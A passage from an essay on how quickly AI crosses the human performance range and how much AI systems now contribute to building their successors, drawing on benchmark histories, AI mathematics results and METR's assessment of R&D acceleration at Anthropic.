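| StarCraft (a strategy video game) | Beginner to high professional | about 21 years |
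| Diagnosing diabetic eye disease | Just below expert to expert | about 10 years |
| Recognising objects in pictures | Untrained to trained person | 3 years |

Apart from picture recognition, none of these seems to be a case where AI passed quickly through the human range. But the sample probably exaggerates how long the passage usually takes. A commenter on Alexander's post observed that people only hold contests between humans and machines where both have a chance of winning, so nobody organises one for compiling spreadsheets. Computers went from useless to superhuman at arithmetic so quickly that it never became a contest.

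Yudkowsky later conceded that he had underestimated how long AI would take to get from the village idiot's apparent level to Einstein's. He added that AI had so far spent less than 7% of its 75-year history, or about five years, moving between the two.

AI can take a long time to cross the human range without slowing down there, if progress is just as slow before and after. Chess allows the clearest comparison. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the best program's rating was about 800 in 1957, 2902 in 2006, when it passed the highest human rating, and 3558 in 2020. That is 43 points a year through the human range and 47 a year above it. The 1957 figure comes from a graph with no stated source, and programs' ratings may not be exactly comparable with people's. Still, the pace doesn't seem to have changed much at the world champion's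 level, as the first view predicts. This is weaker evidence against the second view, because most of these programs played by searching through possible moves and had learned little from human examples.

Progress in Go sped up near the top of the human range. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that programs were better than beginners by 1987 and better than everybody in 2017. By Alexander's account, no program had beaten a professional in an even game as of September 2015, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol six months later. Progress sped up because DeepMind had found a better method, not because Go programs had started designing Go programs, so a speedup in the human range is not necessarily the one that the third view predicts.

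The end points of the crossing can be uncertain, as in StarCraft. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, dates the end of the crossing to 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional, but notes that the comparison with people depends on how fast the program is allowed to give commands.

Whether progress seems to speed up or slow down can also depend on the scale used to measure it. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports results on a test in which a person or program gets five guesses at what a picture contains. The typical untrained person was wrong 19% of the time, and a trained person 5.1%. The best program's error rate was 28.2% in 2010, 15.3% in 2012 and 4.5% in 2015. Progress slowed from about 6 percentage points a year between 2010 and 2012 to less than 4 between 2012 and 2015. But the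 time needed to halve the error rate fell from 2.3 years to 1.7, so by that measure progress sped up.

### Tests that people write and mark

After 2015, programs' scores on the picture test rose more slowly. That could be the slowdown expected under the second view, because the programs learned from labels people had supplied. The test itself could also be the cause, since people had supplied its correct answers too.

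Tests of AI on diabetic eye disease have the same problem. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* explains that the usual standard for a correct diagnosis is the pooled opinion of several experts. A program that noticed signs of disease the whole panel had missed would lose marks. A perfect score requires complete agreement with the experts, so a program that was much better than them at diagnosis could never get one.

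Test scores can hide progress, even when the answer key is correct, because they can't exceed 100%. Suppose a model's odds of answering a question correctly double every three months. If it starts at 6%, it reaches 50% after a year, 94% after two years and 99.6% after three. The score rises by 44 points in each of the first two years and by fewer than 6 in the third, although the odds grow at the same rate throughout. If the people who wrote the test made it only as hard as they could handle themselves, scores will flatten near human level, and progress will appear to slow there.

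FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), little more than a year later, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and solved the last one that had defeated every AI, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Because of such errors, even a flawless mathematician could have lost marks.

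The test can now measure almost no further progress. A system that fails on one such problem in 100 would get all 43 right about 65% of the time. One that fails on one in 10,000 would get them all right 99.6% of the time, so the two would usually get the same perfect score.

Testers can avoid this limit by measuring a result instead of comparing answers with a key. Chess ratings can keep rising because programs can play each other. Persuasion can be measured by how much money listeners give. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), found that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A test with an answer key could not have shown a threefold advantage over professionals. But the study compared AI with humans at only one point in time, so it doesn't show whether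 progress sped up or slowed down on the way to that level.

### The slope since 2023

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. When models get everything right on one test, harder tests can be used to measure further progress, so the index has no fixed maximum. But someone has to write those harder tests.

The index rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025, or about 10 points a year. It then rose to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* places the change around April 2024, after which the best score rose at roughly 15 points a year, about 90% faster than before. Epoch AI's later estimate, with data up to September 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024. Progress therefore sped up once and has continued at a fairly steady rate since.

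The upward bend in April 2024 came too early to be strong evidence for the third view, because language models were still far from matching the people who designed them. A more likely cause is developers' growing use of reinforcement learning for reasoning, much as a new method explains the sudden progress in Go.

The straight line since then is evidence against a slow zone. Over those two years, models went from school mathematics to research mathematics with no visible slowdown. But this doesn't refute the narrower claim that imitation slows an AI's progress, because developers had by then added other methods, as Silver and Sutton recommended. Developers also spent far more on computing every year. If each point on the index costs more than the last, rapidly growing budgets could keep the line straight while progress per dollar fell.

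### Problems that nobody has solved

An open problem has no answer key, so the score isn't limited by what the person who set it knows. In mathematics, a proof checker can mark the answer. People can keep adding harder problems without solving them first. If the second view is right about mathematics, progress should slow on these problems, because solving them takes an AI past what its human teachers know.

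In the summer of 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Its problems are hard, but people have already solved them. That October, an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the claim was retracted. The model had found existing solutions that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, didn't know about.

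Three months later, GPT-5.2 Pro did solve an Erdős problem, and the mathematician Terence Tao called the solution more or less autonomous, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*. He estimated that only 1% or 2% of the open Erdős problems were simple enough for AI to solve with minimal help. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports that a database of attempts showed success rates in the same range. By February, AI tools had helped to solve around 100 Erdős problems, according to Semafor's *AI solves tens of unsolved math problems* (2026). At first the tools mostly searched the literature, and in at least two cases ChatGPT constructed an original proof.

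Tao also warned that a problem may have stayed open for fifty years because nobody seriously tried it. An AI that solves such a problem has found something people didn't know, but they might have found it in an afternoon if they had tried. Human mathematicians regularly solve open problems, so a new solution isn't necessarily superhuman.

Successes on harder problems came quickly. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture. In July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which he said he had found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Adamczewski and Bloom list these results in *FrontierMath Erdős*, but explain why such announcements are poor evidence of AI's general abilities. They draw on a lecture by Tao, who pointed out that companies announce successes and not failures, and often don't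 disclose what an attempt cost or how much mathematicians guided it. Part of the solution may also have already been in the model's training data.

Adamczewski and Bloom therefore gave five AI systems the same 68 open Erdős problems, which Bloom chose because they were interesting and difficult. Each system worked alone, with a budget of $300 per problem, and had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%, and the other four systems solved none. By contrast, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, where the people who wrote the problems knew the answers.

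Solving two of the 68 problems doesn't show that AI progress is slowing. The benchmark can't yet show a trend, because every system from before 2026 would probably have scored zero. Bloom also picked the 68 from 652 problems that were still open in August 2026, after AI had already solved some of the easier ones. Nobody knows how many of the 68 a good mathematician could solve for $300 each, which might pay for a day's work. Two solutions for at most $20,400 could well be better than most professionals would manage.

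### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. If each group answers one problem, about 9% of the problems led to something the company thought worth publishing. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science.

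Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after their release because of a sign error and revised 14 others. In Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative said that OpenAI had released about half of the results without fully verifying them. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought that some proofs contained errors, possibly serious ones.

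Even if a third of the results without a Lean proof were wrong, about 80% of the total would stand. Mathematicians still have to check that a formal statement in Lean means what its title claims. Lean also can't show where an idea came from. OpenAI had earlier published a claimed solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Alpöge and another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem, alleged that the company had used their data and ideas. OpenAI denies this.

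The forum post *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, by djbinder (2026), calls the leading systems superhuman at finding solutions to open problems. With hundreds of results from one model, that description is reasonable if most of them survive checking. The post also says that Alpöge, working with internal Claude models at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. A claim this large needs confirmation from specialists before anyone bases an argument on it.

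In mathematics, AI went from the level of the best school pupils to hundreds of apparently new research results in about fifteen months. If progress slows at the limit of human knowledge, the slowdown should have appeared in that period, but it apparently didn't. However, mathematics is a favourable case because it has proof checkers. Many of the solutions may also combine techniques that people had already published, so people may already have had the means to reach these results, even if they hadn't done so.

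### Uneven abilities

Even within mathematics, AI doesn't reach human level at every task at once. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that AI's greatest mathematical successes have come on Erdős problems, and that mathematicians are trying to work out what makes those problems unusual. AI can also find a proof without explaining it clearly. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read OpenAI's paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

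In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue that this unevenness will last. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments. There are many goals and environments, and no neutral way to weight them. They expect AI to become very capable without its range of abilities ever resembling a person's.

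Whether an AI counts as above human level can depend on how much weight each skill gets. Suppose that people score 100 at everything, and an AI scores 180 at mathematics, 150 at programming and 10 at handling physical objects. With equal weights, the AI's average is 113, which is above human level. If physical skill counts for 60% and the other two for 20% each, its average is 72, and it may take many more years to reach human level.

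Chilson and Schwitzgebel also warn against judging a system by its worst mistakes. An image classifier that confuses a strawberry with a toy poodle may still do better than people on most pictures, and people have blind spots too, such as optical illusions. A system's best results can also mislead. A high IQ score is evidence of a person's other abilities because those abilities tend to go together in people, but they may not in an AI.

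AI does not reach human level at a single moment, which is a problem for any forecast that counts from that moment. It is less of a problem for the four views, because each can refer to a particular ability. Progress may also change speed differently for different abilities. It has not slowed in mathematics at the edge of human knowledge, but it might in law, where an AI still depends on human judges. Designing AI involves both kinds of work.

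## How much AI systems contribute to building their successors

Developers building a new AI model can test whether their code works and measure whether a change made training faster, but they have no test for which experiments are worth running. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but is still much worse than they are at choosing goals.

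### Code, experiments and judgement

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

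Anthropic also tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The size of these gains depends on how inefficient the original code was, so the result doesn't mean Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast. But the models and the researcher had the same task, and within a year AI went from achieving less than a skilled person would in a working day to achieving more.

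Judgement is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction, showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, decided whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. This selection favoured the models, because the researcher's choices left room for improvement. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time.

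OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of labour. The company announced in September that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of work by AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks) for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace, since eight hours an agent spends on a dead end still count as a full day.

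Over six months, people also had to help OpenAI's agents at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. An intervention might take only a minute, so the agents could still have saved most of that time, but somebody had to notice that they needed help. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents independently in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* The agents did the engineering, but the original researchers rejected the resulting papers. Two case studies are too few to show how often this happens, though the result fits what the companies say about judgement.

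### The work that Claude "leads"

Anthropic later tried to measure AI's part in the whole research process. Campbell reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. The Chinese technology site IT之家 explains the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator rated AI's part in it on Epoch AI's scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (AI does all the work by itself).

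"Leads" means level 4, where AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. The share at that level had been below 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at least a collaboration between people and AI, but none of it reached level 5.

Anthropic's own model rated the tasks, and it may have rated them too high or misjudged how much staff contributed. If it made the same errors for both months, the increase is more reliable than the 26% itself. But the increase can still exaggerate how much people's work has changed. If staff used to correct Claude five times during a task and now correct it once, the whole task may move up to level 4, even if they save only a few minutes.

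### Why a large share can mean a small speed-up

Suppose a project takes people a year, and AI then takes over a share s of the work and does it in no time. The rest still takes 1 − s years, so the project becomes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − s)

The speed-up is 1.35 if s is 26%, 5 if s is 80%, and 100 if s is 99%. These figures follow from Amdahl's law, which also explains Thorstad's example of the algorithm that can become at most ten times as fast. Nearly all of the possible speed-up comes from automating the last few tasks.

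The companies' percentages don't measure s in this formula, because s is a share of the time that the whole project would take without AI. Anthropic's 80% is a share of lines of code. If writing code took up 30% of the project's time and AI did 80% of that work instantly, s would be 24% and the speed-up only 1.32. The 26% doesn't measure s either, because people still spend time supervising the tasks that Claude leads.

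Some of AI's work also saves no time because nobody would otherwise have done it. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic probably wouldn't have had someone spend four years on them, so they didn't bring the next model four years closer.

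The published shares can also make AI's effect look too small, because AI speeds up tasks that it doesn't lead. If AI does 26% of the work on a one-year project in no time, doubles the speed of another 64% and leaves the last 10% unchanged, the project takes 0.32 + 0.10 = 0.42 years. That is a speed-up of about 2.4, compared with 1.35 if AI affected only the first 26%.

Both companies have run into bottlenecks or expect to. At Anthropic, people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, although an automated reviewer now does part of that job. OpenAI says that computing power already limits progress and may matter more as other obstacles disappear. Its researchers ran more experiments per person in August than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, but they also had much more computing power, so the agents don't explain the whole increase.

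### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

Another approach is to measure how quickly the models improve and then ask why. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, did this in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considered this estimate very uncertain and said the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the pace of improvement since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

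METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI means recursive self-improvement), Rodriguez explains that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it had lasted. If the earlier pace was 1, the current pace is 1.9, and AI's part of the increase is 80% of 0.9, or 0.72, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

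That is the most direct published estimate of how much AI contributes, but outsiders can't check it properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to say exactly how much.

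The result also depends on which models METR counts and how it analyses the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. The 1.4 figure is closer to the fairly steady rise since 2024 on Epoch AI's public index.

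Much of the case for a lasting acceleration rests on unreleased models, whose scores are the hardest for outsiders to check. The blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and no other change in pace, but that the scores of the newest internal models rule out that interpretation.

METR warned that progress during its baseline period, from 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. But Epoch AI found a speed-up in 2024 on three of four measures, at about the start of that period, so the recent acceleration seems to be in addition to the earlier one. METR's index also covers tasks that are easy to verify, where reinforcement learning works best, so it may exaggerate progress at research as a whole.

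Anthropic's estimates were lower than METR's. Its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained doubling of pace due to AI. According to thezvi, the card put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more. The card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, put it at 1.7. METR explained that its figure was higher because it had included newer, unreleased models. The estimates don't really conflict, since Anthropic's all fall within METR's range, and even METR's central figures put AI's own effect below a doubling.

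METR disagreed with part of Anthropic's August risk report. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public version of the risk report "overall understates" the acceleration.

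Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as progress at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. By November, the company was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" that standard. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Because the measurement is so uncertain, whether the pace is still rising matters more than whether it is 1.9 or 2 times the earlier rate.

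### How much faster the researchers would have to work

Cotra argues that AI must be speeding up researchers by far more than a factor of two. AI capabilities depend on computing power as well as better software, and the growth of computing power hasn't accelerated. Suppose each used to contribute 0.5 to a total pace of 1. For the pace to reach 2, software has to contribute 1.5, so it must improve three times as fast. Cotra puts the factor at about 2 to 3.

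Software research requires both researchers' time and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which the two matter equally, so the pace of discovery grows with the square root of each. If computing power stays the same, researchers must work nine times as fast to make discoveries three times as fast. Her range of 2 to 3 therefore becomes 4 to 9. She raises this to about 10 because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster.

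The table applies her first two steps to METR's low, central and high figures. It assumes that AI causes 80% of the acceleration and that software and computing power contributed equally to the earlier pace. It leaves out her adjustment for harder ideas.

| Overall pace | Pace with AI's effect alone | Pace of software progress | Researchers' speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 2.4 | 6 |
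| 3 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 18 |

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If the pace of discovery depended mostly on researchers, and grew with the 0.8th power of their speed, the middle row would require them to work about 3 times as fast instead of 6. If it depended mostly on experiments, and grew with only the 0.25th power of researchers' speed, they would have to work about 35 times as fast, which is hard to believe.

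Cotra notes that her estimate agrees surprisingly well with what Anthropic's staff say. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, on average. That was double what staff had said about Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. But METR considered the informal Slack polls behind these figures very weak evidence. People put little effort into their answers, and a gain for one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

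Earlier surveys of this kind have also had problems. In March, Anthropic polled 130 research staff, and the median respondent said Mythos Preview let them produce about 4 times as much, though the company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. In May, METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and its framing, and because earlier research had shown that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

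The bottleneck formula gives another reason to doubt a tenfold gain. AI would have to do 90% of the researchers' work instantly, or more than 90% at a finite speed. Anthropic's index for July describes mostly collaboration, in which people still spend time on each task. Claude may have improved a good deal between July and October, but a factor between two and six seems to fit the companies' descriptions of the work better.

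### Whether the acceleration feeds on itself

A faster pace alone doesn't establish that progress will keep accelerating. In the growth model, that depends on r, the returns to ability. To estimate r, researchers would have to compare AI's contribution at several levels of ability. The estimates of 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9 rose as Anthropic and METR added newer models, but they come from overlapping data, and the uncertainty around each is larger than the differences between them. METR's 1.9 also compares the average pace before October 2025 with the average pace after it, so it can't show whether the pace rose further after that date.

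Cotra explains how fast AI's contribution would have to grow to sustain the faster pace. Suppose that at the old pace the research effort needed for each advance grew by 50% a year, and companies kept up by hiring. At twice the pace, each year brings two years' worth of added difficulty, so the effort needed grows by a factor of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. If hiring still supplies a factor of 1.5, AI's contribution has to grow by 50% a year to supply the rest. Progress falls back towards its old pace if AI's contribution grows more slowly than that, and accelerates if it grows faster.

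The numbers in this example are invented, but if researchers' real productivity had doubled in a few months, as the polls suggest, AI's help would be growing far faster than the example requires. Cotra says that naively extrapolating compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation assumes the feedback stays strong well beyond the range where anyone has measured it.

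METR found no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But it had little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind the conclusion. Recent forecasts have sometimes been too cautious. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

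Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Better models therefore won't necessarily make it easier to tell how much AI systems contribute to building their successors.

### Still led by people

The evidence best fits the third of Yudkowsky's stages, in which AI does a significant share of the work but nearly all progress still depends on the programmers' creativity. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR judged in November that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training entirely by itself. Staff mostly used the models as assistants. On narrow tasks, such as making training code faster, AI has already passed the fourth stage, in which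 programmers are still ahead of it.

METR's figures could make the crossover seem closer than this, because the growth model adds the contributions of AI and people as if either could continue alone, when at present only people's could. Of a total pace of 1.9, AI contributes 0.72 and everything else contributes 1.18. If half of the earlier pace came from computing power, people's own contribution is only 0.68, slightly less than AI's. But if Anthropic lost its AI, its pace would fall to roughly 1.2. If it lost its researchers, progress would probably come close to stopping, since nobody would choose the experiments or decide which results to trust.

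AI can speed up AI research a lot before it matches its developers at everything. Anthropic argues that great insights are rare in AI and that most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It thinks that setting the direction may be only a single-digit percentage of the work. If it were 5% and AI did the rest instantly, research could go up to 20 times as fast while people still made every important choice. This assumes that experiments could run that much faster, and that researchers would take no longer to choose among them when they had 20 times as many results to consider.
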